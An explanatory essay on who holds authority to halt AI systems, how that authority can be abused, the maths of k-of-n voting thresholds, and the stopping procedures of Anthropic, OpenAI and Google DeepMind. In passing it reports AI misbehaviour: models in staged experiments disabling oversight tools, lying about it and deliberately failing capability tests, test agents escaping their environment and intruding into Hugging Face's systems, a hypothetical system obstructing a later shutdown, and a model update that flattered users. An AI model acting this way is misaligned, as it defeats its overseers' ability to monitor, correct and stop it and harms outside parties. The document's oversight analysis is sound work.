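# Who can halt AI systems, and how that authority concentrates power

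## What halt authority is and why holding it is a form of power

Halt authority is the recognised power to order that an AI system stop running, stop training or stop serving its users. A halt is an order or mechanism that does this. AI companies, governments and data centre operators each hold part of this power, and makers of AI chips could hold some too. Having the authority is different from being able to shut a system down, since an engineer may have the password but no right to use it for that purpose, and a minister may have the right but not the password. The subject has become pressing because AI systems now use browsers, code and payment accounts for long periods without supervision, so a fault can do damage before anyone notices it. The two main worries in the debate are that nobody will stop a dangerous system in time and that those who can stop systems will use that power for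 purposes unrelated to danger.

The stop button on an escalator raises both worries on a small scale. Anyone may press it, and nobody needs training to see when they should. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his clothing, which tightened around his throat. Surveillance video shows riders passing him for more than twenty minutes. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026), about twelve people walked by before a passer-by called the emergency services. None of them pressed the button. A transit employee finally did, and McCluskey died ten days later. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the law professor Oren Perez begins with this death and develops a general theory of stopping machines. A missed halt is a failure to stop a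 system that someone should have stopped, or a stop that comes too late.

Pressing the button can also do harm. An emergency stop takes effect at once and can throw riders off their feet, so operators use a slower "glide stop" for routine purposes. A halt without good cause, whether by mistake or by abuse, is a wrongful halt. Measures to prevent wrongful halts tend to make people more likely to miss necessary ones, and vice versa. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its buttons for fear of pranksters, as Perez recounts, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Boston's authority responded to McCluskey's death by urging riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July 2026, someone pressed stop within about two minutes. One rescue proves little about the campaign, but the button was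 there both times and only the behaviour of the people nearby had changed.

### Four questions, of which a switch answers one

Perez breaks any arrangement for stopping a machine into four questions. The first, which he calls technical affordances, is what can be stopped, where, how fast and with what side effects. The second, interruption authority, is who may stop it and over whose objection. The third, epistemic triggers, is what evidence justifies stopping it. The fourth, epistemic standing, is whose knowledge counts in reaching or contesting that decision. The answers get more complicated from one kind of machine to the next.

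| | What can be stopped | Who may stop it | On what evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | The steps, at once and usually safely | Anyone present | A hazard in plain view | Any bystander's |
| Chemical plant | The process, in stages, because an abrupt stop is dangerous | Trained operators, regulators, courts | Thresholds that standards fix in advance | Certified experts' and officials' |
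| Railway | Trains on a shared line, with effects on the trains behind | Passengers raise the alarm; drivers and controllers can act on it | Signals that rule books define | Passengers' and staff's |
| AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools) | One part at a time, while others may keep running | Developers, customers and infrastructure firms, each for its own part | Largely the company's own judgement | Scattered among developer, customer and user |

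Industrial accidents show that the questions are separate. At a DuPont plant in Texas in 2014, alarms sounded as pressure rose. The operators had the authority to act, but they mistook the readings for a familiar nuisance, and the leak killed four workers. After a 2012 fire at a Chevron refinery, California gave every refinery employee the right to recommend a shutdown, so more people's knowledge can inform the decision, but it left the order itself to the qualified operator in charge.

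"Kill switch", the most common phrase in public debate, addresses only the question of what can be stopped and leaves the other three open. Perez tested how much this matters by classifying about 1,400 cases from a public database of AI incidents. He used two language models from rival companies and settled the hard cases himself. Of the 1,213 cases he kept, about 80 percent involved no stop. A built-in technical cut-off stopped the system in only 32 of the other 241, while companies, agencies, courts and infrastructure providers stopped it in the rest. In 632 of the cases without a stop, one was possible but nobody had the means to carry it out. By his count, the legal authority was missing in 506 of these and the technology in 126.

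The figure of 506 depends heavily on his decision to class deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, although his coding rules also record that no reliable technique exists for screening such content in advance. The pattern reverses for systems that act on their own, where 30 of 35 gaps were technical. These systems cause the most concern, and often there is also no technical means of halting them.

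### Why AI makes the other questions harder

A person in distress is evidence that an escalator should be stopped. An AI agent, by contrast, may go wrong through a series of small steps that each look reasonable, so no single step would justify a halt. It may also hide or distort the evidence. In experiments that Perez reviews, models disabled the tools meant to oversee them and denied it afterwards, or deliberately failed tests of their abilities. These situations were staged, and nobody knows how common such conduct is in ordinary use.

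In July 2026, some 700 AI agents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of U.S. Rep. Ted Lieu, describes the agents as roaming the internet unchecked for those four days. Lieu has sponsored a bill to require shutdown capabilities. Yet a switch would not have helped OpenAI before it knew the agents were its own, because it lacked a trigger, the event or evidence that permits or requires a halt.

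Deciding who may stop an AI system is harder when the system is an agent, because an agent runs in several places at once. Perez counts at least six points where someone could intervene: the model, its connections to other services, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the electricity supply. Different firms usually control them. If the model's provider stops it from producing anything new, instructions already sent may still take effect. If a customer shuts down the server that runs the agent's program, someone can restart the program elsewhere. Intervening at any of these points does not reverse messages sent, payments made or files deleted.

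Halts also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. When the US order of June 2026 led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models, every user lost access to them. Other halts could do far more harm. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down a system inside data centres as relatively straightforward, but questions whether anyone could stop one that had spread across personal computers. It lists last resorts for further research, including switching off parts of the electrical grid and disabling electronics over a wide area. A halt of that kind would itself be a disaster, so the evidence for it would have to be very strong.

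### How a power to stop becomes a power to command

Someone who holds only halt authority cannot tell a company what to build, whom to serve or what to charge, but can often get their way on these decisions anyway. They need only some freedom to choose whom to halt and for how long.

Whoever holds halt authority can favor one company over another by choosing which system to halt. Halting one company's system while leaving a rival's alone sends customers to the rival. This works even if the evidence against the halted system is genuine, because the holder need only look harder at one company than at another. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the government reportedly had no plans in the June 2026 case for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Such selective use is hard to challenge because any regulator has to begin somewhere, which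 makes unequal treatment weak evidence of a bad motive.

The holder may also control how long a halt lasts. Neither a stated end date nor a judge's ruling does much to limit a halt if the holder can simply order another. Few would dispute that the US Department of the Interior had reason to worry about drilling after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. It suspended deepwater drilling for six months, and a court blocked the suspension as too sweeping. The department withdrew that order and issued a second with the same effect. An appeals court later held that the ruling had applied only to the first. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies eventually went bankrupt.

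A holder with both freedoms can demand something in return for not ordering a halt. Suppose a halt would cost a company $100 million, and the company sees a one-in-five chance that refusing a demand will bring one. Refusing would then mean an expected loss of $20 million, so the company does better to accept any demand that costs less. If it accepts, no halt takes place, the public notices nothing, and no court has an order to review. The longer the halt might last, the larger the demand the company will accept. The same reasoning applies to a private supplier of computing power and to a state that controls chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a "pause button" for the training of very large models, describes the narrow points in the chip supply chain as "tangible leverage points". Whoever controls those points could use the same leverage for other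 ends.

A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was a public attempt at this kind of bargaining. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's model, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The administration threatened to punish the company, then designated it a supply chain risk, which could force government contractors to drop Claude, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). In August a federal judge, Rita Lin, struck down the designation as a violation of the company's constitutional rights. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she noted the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which was hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

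Anthropic lost customers, but this was not strictly a halt, since Claude kept running for everyone else. The threat also failed, as Anthropic sued and kept its two limits. A company with fewer other customers would have had more reason to give in. The courts gave Anthropic only partial relief. By early April Judge Lin in California had blocked a broader government ban on the company's technology. But the Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a risk under a different statute, and the company was still contesting that designation before an appeals court in Washington when Lin ruled. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that in April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation for the time being, while accepting that Anthropic would probably suffer "some irreparable harm". A week after Lin's ruling, a Pentagon official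 insisted that the company was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

### Halting, restarting and making the rules

The harm a halt does depends largely on who can end it. That power, called restart authority, need not belong to whoever ordered the halt. Halting and restarting also call for different evidence. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of a second fatal crash, before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban twenty months later, after specifying the repairs that every aircraft needed before flying again. A halt based on thin evidence is easier to accept when there is a known way to end it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) makes a related distinction between a temporary "off-switch" and a permanent "kill-switch",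 and argues that even an AI system with legal rights could be subject to the off-switch under ordinary rules of due process.

Whoever makes the rules for halting also holds power, because they decide in advance, for everyone, what triggers a halt and what a halted company must do to resume. An official who must halt any system that crosses a published line, and no others, has little to bargain with. If the official instead decides case by case and also sets the terms for resuming, they can in effect write a separate law for each company. Rozenshtein argues that if the federal government intends to switch advanced models on and off, Congress has to supply the standards and the process.

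Older statutes separate these powers in different ways. A US workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant. The Secretary of Labor has to ask a court, which takes longer but provides a second opinion. Under the Clean Air Act, the environmental regulator can act faster by issuing its own order when a lawsuit would be impracticable, but the order lasts at most sixty days.

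All these arrangements are default-on, meaning the activity continues until someone stops it. In a default-off arrangement, the system stops unless someone renews its permission to run. Victorian railways had a rule of this type. Guards placed small explosive charges on the track behind a stalled train, and a driver who set one off had to stop, proceed with caution, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. Some researchers now propose AI chips that need periodic authorisation to keep working.

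Default-off protects against a holder who is asleep, absent or afraid to act, because inaction produces a halt. For the same reason, the holder's negligence causes a wrongful halt. Default-off also makes abuse harder to notice. Under default-on, a holder who wants to punish a company has to issue an order and probably give reasons for it, whereas under default-off the holder can just let a permission lapse. As Perez points out, such a scheme is only as good as the renewal decision and the evidence behind it.

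### The case for speed and the case for restraint

People who want a strong, unified halt authority point first to how fast harm can spread. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* argues that authorities may need to rapidly shut down a data centre that is running an AI system out of human control or being used for a large cyberattack. Divided control can be weak in such a case. When the Conficker computer worm began spreading in 2008, containing it depended on voluntary work by antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers. A participant later recalled that the group could not force anyone to do anything, because people would have quit. A single authority would still have to coordinate a halt by reaching every place where the system runs, stopping each in a sensible order and checking that each had stopped.

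Those who fear concentrated power mostly accept that someone must be able to halt a dangerous system. According to Rozenshtein, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in June 2026 that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, but with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that neither concentrated nor widely spread control of AI is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on accountability and on whether people can contest decisions.

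Much of the disagreement depends on how quickly harm grows compared with the time a group needs to decide, and on how much damage a mistaken halt would do. If harm spreads in minutes and mistakenly halting the system for a day would do little damage, a single person should be able to order the halt. If harm builds over months and hospitals depend on the system, decision-makers have time to consult others and good reason to. The number of people who must agree matters a great deal in the difficult cases, where harm spreads quickly and a halt would also do serious damage.

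Perez proposes time-limited orders for such cases. An agency could act at once against serious and imminent harm, but it would have to give reasons and name the conditions for resuming. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was needed, and those affected would get prompt review. These limits would make selective and indefinite halts harder to sustain. They would do less against the threat of a halt, which can succeed before anyone issues an order.

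## How the number of people who must agree changes the two kinds of error

A group that shares halt authority needs a rule for how many members must agree before a system stops. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda on extreme risks from AI, mentions two extremes, requiring consensus among everyone who oversees the system or letting any one of them order a shutdown alone. Between these are "k of n" rules, under which at least k of the n members must vote to halt. Lowering k makes a missed halt less likely but a wrongful halt more likely.

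Suppose each holder votes to halt with probability x, independently of the others. The chance that at least k of the n do so is

H(k, x) = Σ C(n, j) · x^j · (1 − x)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n. The next two factors give the chance that those j people vote to halt and the rest do not, and the sum covers every outcome with enough votes to halt. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) uses the same formula for committees that accept or reject business projects. Its results apply here if "accept" is read as "halt", so that accepting a bad project corresponds to a wrongful halt and rejecting a good one to a missed halt.

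### Five fallible holders

Take five holders who each vote to halt 80 percent of the time in a real emergency and 5 percent of the time otherwise.

| Votes needed | Chance of a halt in a real emergency | Chance of a halt otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 94.2% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 73.7% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 32.8% | almost nil |

One such person deciding alone would halt the system in 80 percent of emergencies and 5 percent of ordinary decisions. Requiring two or three votes out of five reduces both missed emergencies and wrongful halts. If any one of the five can halt the system, almost a quarter of ordinary decisions end in a wrongful halt, and if all five must agree, they miss two emergencies in three.

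Wrongful halts make up a larger share of all halts than the table suggests, because emergencies are rare. If one decision in a hundred concerns a real emergency, about 96 percent of halts under the one-vote rule are wrongful. The figure is 69 percent with two votes and 11 percent with three. Engineers who design automatic shutdowns for industrial plants call a wrongful halt a spurious trip. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, warns that operators lose trust in a system that trips too often and may bypass it, and that every restart is another chance for human error. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with AI models, describes a similar "alert fatigue" in people who monitor models. Frequent wrongful halts can therefore lower the 80 percent assumed in the calculation and cause missed halts later.

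### Weighing the two mistakes

The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. Let e be the chance that a decision concerns a real emergency, M the cost of a missed halt and W the cost of a wrongful one. The expected loss per decision is

loss = e · M · (1 − H(k, 0.8)) + (1 − e) · W · H(k, 0.05).

With e = 0.01, W = 10 and M = 1,000, the loss is 2.24 when a halt requires one vote, 0.29 when it requires two, 0.59 when it requires three and 6.72 when it requires all five. Requiring two votes is therefore best. If the harm from a missed halt (M) is only 100, the loss is 0.23 with two votes and 0.07 with three, so requiring three is best.

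The two-vote and three-vote rules give different results only when exactly two of the five voters choose to halt. A vote to halt is 16 times as likely in an emergency as otherwise (0.8 against 0.05), while a vote against halting is 4.75 times as likely when there is no emergency (0.95 against 0.2). Two votes for and three against therefore multiply the odds of an emergency by 16² / 4.75³, or about 2.4. This raises the odds from 1 to 99 before the vote to about 1 to 41 after it. There is almost certainly no emergency in this case, but halting is still worthwhile if missing an emergency does more than 41 times as much harm as halting without one.

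The same reasoning gives a range for each threshold in this example. Three votes are best when a missed halt does between about half and 41 times as much harm as a wrongful one, and two are best between 41 and about 3,150 times. Any one holder should be able to halt the system alone only above that range. Unanimity makes sense only if a missed emergency does less than a hundredth of the harm of a wrongful halt, which is very unlikely for a dangerous AI system. Sah and Stiglitz call an organisation in which any one unit can approve a project a polyarchy, and one in which every level must approve it a hierarchy. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, a later note on their work, concludes that either pure form is usually somewhat inefficient.

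The loss formula also explains some disagreements about who should be able to halt AI. Only the ratio of e · M to (1 − e) · W affects the choice of threshold. Two people may agree that a missed halt would cause a loss of 1,000 and a wrongful one a loss of 10, but if one thinks emergencies are ten times rarer than the other does, that person should want three votes where the other wants two. Sah and Stiglitz prove more generally that the worse the mix of projects before a committee, the more votes it should require.

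They also find that a larger committee needs a higher threshold, though the threshold should grow by less than the membership. If the threshold stays the same, adding members to make a group more representative can unintentionally make a halt easier to trigger. For example, if the five holders become nine and three votes are still enough, the chance of a wrongful halt rises from 0.12 to 0.84 percent.

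### Good intentions and the unilateralist's curse

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show that when any member of a group can act alone, the group acts too often, even if every member wants what is best for everyone. Each member estimates the action's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive, so the action happens whenever the most optimistic member's estimate is positive. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. In its example, the action's true value is one standard deviation of the error below zero, and with four members the chance that someone takes it is about half.

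A rule that lets any holder halt a system fits this description. A unanimity rule creates the opposite problem, which Bostrom and colleagues also discuss. When everyone must cooperate, the most pessimistic member can block a good initiative, as with the veto in the UN Security Council, one of their examples. If all holders must agree to halt an AI system, the holder least worried about it decides whether it keeps running.

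One remedy that needs no change in the rule is for a holder to ask, before acting alone, what the right decision would be if every other holder had looked at the evidence and decided against a halt. In one version of the model, a member of a group of four should act only if the estimated value of acting exceeds one standard deviation of the error. Most people cannot do this calculation in an emergency, so a vote is more practical. In simulations with five members, majority voting came close to the results of someone who knew the true value.

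Critics doubt that people are as ready to act alone as the model assumes. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissenters already hold people back. Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress came from people their principle would have restrained, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers as a hard case. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the mathematics but argues that existing institutions often keep the problem in check. He expects it to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and puts future AI in all three categories.

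Applying the model mechanically can mislead, as the escalator at Davis station shows. Anyone there could have pressed the stop button, so the model would predict too many stops. If each of the dozen passers-by had independently had a one-in-five chance of pressing it, the chance of somebody pressing it would have been 93 percent, but nobody did. Giving everyone the authority to halt a system does little good when each person is very unlikely to use it, or when people take one another's inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong.

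### Holders who adjust to the rule

So far x has stayed the same whatever the threshold, but people may vote differently when they know that others must agree. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, let decision-makers choose their own standards. Those who could approve a project alone set a stricter standard than those who needed someone else to approve it too.

A holder who needs two co-signers may therefore sign a halt on weaker evidence. Suppose a three-vote rule makes each holder readier to sign, so that each votes to halt in 90 percent of emergencies and 15 percent of other cases. The group then halts in 99.1 percent of emergencies and 2.7 percent of other cases. These rates are almost the same as those for two votes from the original, more careful holders, so requiring a third signature makes almost no difference.

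The adjustment is not inevitable. In their 1988 paper, the same economists describe a case in which each member receives only a yes-or-no signal that is right more often than wrong. Following the signal is then best however many members must agree. A holder with a plain checklist is closer to this case than one who must judge how worried to be.

### When holders are wrong together

The formula's most doubtful assumption is that the holders err independently. Five officials who read the same report from the same laboratory will tend to make the same mistake. Suppose that 30 percent of the time all five vote as a bloc, with the same chance of voting to halt as a single person (80 percent in an emergency and 5 percent otherwise), and that the rest of the time they vote independently. A three-vote rule then halts in about 90 percent of emergencies instead of 94, and wrongful halts become nearly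 fourteen times as common, rising from 0.12 percent to about 1.6 percent of other cases.

A higher threshold can't solve this. Even if all five must agree, wrongful halts stay at 1.5 percent, because all the members sometimes make the same mistake. Missed halts can't fall below 6 percent, however low the threshold. In the two examples with costs, the best thresholds are still two and three votes, but the expected loss more than triples in each.

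In safety engineering, the beta factor is the share of failures that hit all components together. Ye shows that once a shutdown needs at least two sensors to agree, the rate of false trips is roughly beta times the rate for a single sensor, however many more must agree. Making the sensors less alike therefore helps more than requiring another one to agree. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes in its handbook for risk analysts that the beta model leaves out failures that affect only some of the components. In its own standard models, it estimates separately how often two, three or more components fail together. An analysis of halt authority needs similar detail, because two holders who work for the same company may share a bias that the others lack.

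*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends that AI actions with greater possible consequences should require stronger authorisation and checks that share fewer weaknesses. Checks that rely on the same AI model, data source or infrastructure can fail together. If five holders of the authority to halt a system all ask the same AI model whether there is an emergency, requiring all five to agree is nearly the same as requiring only one to decide.

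Discussion among the holders can correct a mistake when one of them knows something the others do not, but it can also spread one person's error to everyone. A reader commenting on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* suggests that people form their opinions separately and act on them jointly. For halts, this would mean that each holder records a provisional vote before hearing the others.

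### Capturing the holders

Sah and Stiglitz assume that all members want the same thing and differ only in judgement. Someone who wants to misuse a halt will try to bribe, threaten or replace holders, which would make that assumption false. If k of n holders must agree to a halt, it takes k captured holders to force one and n − k + 1 to block one. These numbers add up to n + 1, so raising k makes halts harder to force but easier to block. If three of five must agree, forcing or blocking a halt takes three people. If two of five must agree, forcing a halt takes two people and blocking one takes four.

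Capturing one of the five holders can raise either error rate. If that holder always votes to halt, the chance of a wrongful halt under a two-vote rule rises from 2.3 to 18.5 percent, because a mistake by any one of the four honest holders is then enough to cause a halt. Under a three-vote rule it rises only to 1.4 percent. If the captured holder instead never votes to halt, the group is more likely to miss an emergency. It then halts the system in 97 percent of emergencies under the two-vote rule, but in only 82 percent under the three-vote rule.

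Thresholds also limit the bargaining power that comes with halt authority. If any one of five people can halt a company's system, the company must appease all five. If all five must agree, no single holder can threaten the company with a halt, but each can offer to block one, which may be very valuable to a company that deserves to be halted. To guard against threats of a shutdown, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* recommends that only secure and trustworthy institutions have access to the shutdown mechanism, and that their access be revocable. Revocation raises the same problem, because whoever can remove holders can change the outcome of a vote.

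### The time each signature takes

Each additional signature also delays the halt. Suppose that all five holders receive the request at once, that all will agree, and that each takes an hour on average to answer, with answers equally likely to arrive at any moment. The first signature then comes after 12 minutes on average, the second after 27, the third after 47 and the fifth after 137. If the request instead passes from one person to the next, three signatures take three hours on average. Sah and Stiglitz likewise find that committees whose members evaluate a project simultaneously lose the least time and hierarchies lose the most.

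A delay of twenty minutes can outweigh the benefit of a third vote. In the example where M is 100, requiring three votes instead of two reduces the average loss per decision by about 0.16. But if waiting twenty minutes longer adds more than about 17 to the damage in an emergency, requiring two votes is better. Since 17 is less than twice the loss from a wrongful halt, the third vote is worth requiring only if harm builds up fairly slowly.

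Collecting votes may also alert the system that the holders want to stop it. *ARCHES* describes a committee member who suspects that an AI system is dangerous but hesitates to propose a shutdown. If the others reject the proposal and the system finds out, the system may make a later shutdown harder. A lower threshold reduces this risk because fewer people need convincing. Private channels for discussion also reduce it.

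Some measures short of a full halt can give the group time to decide. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that when an AI system acts faster than its overseers can detect and intervene, the surrounding controls should slow it down or hold back its outputs until the overseers catch up. *Deployment Corrections* recommends a low threshold of evidence for mild measures, such as filtering a model's outputs, and a high one for shutdown. The number of votes required could vary in the same way. One holder might be able to slow a system for an hour, while a full halt would need three holders. This works only if slowing the system does little harm and the holder cannot repeat the measure indefinitely.

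### How default-off reverses the count

Under a default-off arrangement, the system runs only if enough holders sign. If k of n must sign, the system halts once n − k + 1 refuse, because too few holders remain to reach k. With five holders and three required signatures, three refusals halt the system, the same number as when three signatures are required to halt it. With four required signatures, two refusals are enough. Requiring all five lets any one holder halt the system, with the 22.6 percent rate of wrongful halts, even though it sounds like the most careful form of shared control.

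Ye illustrates the reversal with two safety valves on one pipeline. Either valve can stop the flow, so both must stay open for it to continue. Sah and Stiglitz find the same equivalence in organisations. If projects go ahead unless someone vetoes them, letting any one unit veto a project gives the same results as requiring every unit to approve it. Anyone comparing proposals for shared control, such as control over chip licences or over a blockchain committee's power to pause, therefore has to check whether the stated number of votes is needed to start a halt or to prevent one.

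Default-on and default-off are equivalent only if everyone answers, because silence counts towards a halt only under default-off. Suppose each holder fails to answer one time in ten, and two votes or two refusals halt the system. Default-on then halts it in 97.6 percent of emergencies and 1.8 percent of other cases, while default-off halts it in 99.6 percent of emergencies and 15.6 percent of other cases. Default-off catches most of the emergencies that default-on misses, but it makes wrongful halts more than eight times as common.

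If the system needs fresh permission every week, a 15.6 percent chance of a wrongful halt at each renewal adds up to about eight a year. Requiring three signatures instead of four cuts this to about one a year, but raises the share of emergencies missed from less than 1 percent to more than 4 percent. Less frequent renewals would also reduce wrongful halts, but a dangerous system could then run for longer before its permission lapsed.

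## Who can stop a model inside an AI company

At the leading AI companies, one or two executives make most decisions about whether to keep training a model or release it, though a board or committee can sometimes overrule them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and contain much more about releasing a model than about withdrawing one.

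### From alarm to decision

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), experts inside the company write a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft. The chief executive and a member of staff called the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will train or release. Afterwards they inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees meant to protect the company's public mission. The policy does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree.

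The board and the trust must also approve the report when the case for going ahead depends largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks that other companies' models already create. Going ahead then takes four approvals, so a single refusal is enough to stop it.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of internal safety leaders, reviews a model's safeguards and recommends release, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI said when it last revised its framework that the company's leadership makes the final decision. But the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit parent's board, can overrule the leadership. In a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the committee may demand safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

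The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice and that its questions had held up other models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring. Kolter said nobody at the company had pushed back. OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee stopped something dangerous or only asked for more tests.

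Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the decision to an unnamed "appropriate governance function" and identifies nobody who could overrule a decision to release. According to Google's annual report on responsible AI (2026), a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases. A separate council on artificial general intelligence includes senior managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The newsletter frontierrisk calls the framework's governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement (*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*).

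| | Who raises the alarm | Who decides | Who can overrule | What the written power covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Internal experts; staff who report breaches | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, when the case depends on rivals' risks | Training and release |
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Safety and Security Committee | Release, and further development at the highest risk level |
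| Google DeepMind | Internal evaluators | Launch Review forum | Nobody named | Release, and high-risk use inside the company |

### Models that are already running

Perez compared forty laws, standards and company frameworks and found that none of these three companies' frameworks provides for halting a model already in use. The texts largely support his finding. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to halt further development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level until it has specified suitable safeguards, but this rule concerns development rather than models already in use. Under Google's framework, new evidence about a released model may lead to a revised risk assessment, but there is no step for withdrawing the model if that assessment is bad.

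Anthropic's policy comes slightly closer. The company promises to "strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" where that would make its models safer, and pausing deployment could mean taking a public model offline. Its regular risk reports also cover released models, which gives the executives an occasion to reconsider them. But the policy sets no trigger or procedure for withdrawing a model, and a review every few months helps little in an emergency. Microsoft's general standard for AI products, which Perez also examined, is more practical. It requires developers to describe how to roll a system back and how long it takes to switch off a feature for everyone.

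All three companies have also signed a European code of practice that can require them to withdraw or recall a model, though each judges for itself whether the risk is acceptable. Companies also halt running models without a written procedure. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Anthropic took two models offline within hours in June 2026 to comply with a US order. The public cannot know in advance what would make a company withdraw a model.

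For systems in its own research, OpenAI has since gone further than its framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes an urgent alert that goes to the safety, security and research teams when automated monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The company expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

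In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, on safeguards from training to public release. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI can now stop the output of models in research within 35 seconds of an order. Work also stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet. Perez wrote before this announcement, and his finding no longer describes OpenAI's research practice, although it still holds for the frameworks.

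The switch accounts for very little of the remaining delay. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting suspicious activity, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to investigate. Up to an hour can therefore pass before anyone orders a halt, which takes 35 seconds to carry out. These rules apply to research, where halting a model does the least harm. A mistaken pause there wastes OpenAI's time and money, whereas a mistaken halt of a public model would cut off its customers.

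### Who noticed in July 2026, and who stopped it

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team stopped them. The team had no authority over OpenAI's models, but it could defend the systems it controlled. OpenAI had full authority over the agents, and some of its staff had noticed a problem weeks earlier. On 27 June, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test the agents were taking, but advised that stopping it "was not required". After a server crashed on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July.

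Not For Private Gain estimates that OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to its own agents, and says OpenAI did so only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack. Perez puts the time at four days. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning did not run on these tests.

People who had the authority to halt the test, and some of the evidence for doing so, did not halt it. The responders in June treated continuing as the default and looked for a reason to stop. If the later 30-minute rule had covered the test and the activity had set off an alert, they would have had to show that the activity was harmless or pause it. Nothing public shows whether the Safety and Security Committee knew of the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation.

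Afterwards, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and restored them one by one. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for hacking. It paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer.

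Perez points out that OpenAI kept developing Astra in isolated environments, although its framework speaks of halting development at the Critical level. OpenAI restarted the largest training run on 28 August, and four days later its *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI had still not written safeguards for that level into its framework and was improvising them. OpenAI can reply that it had described its safeguards publicly in a different document. Nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the matter. OpenAI had set the trigger, judged whether Astra had reached it, chosen what to halt and decided when to restart.

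### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

A company can also change the conditions for a halt before they are met. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026.

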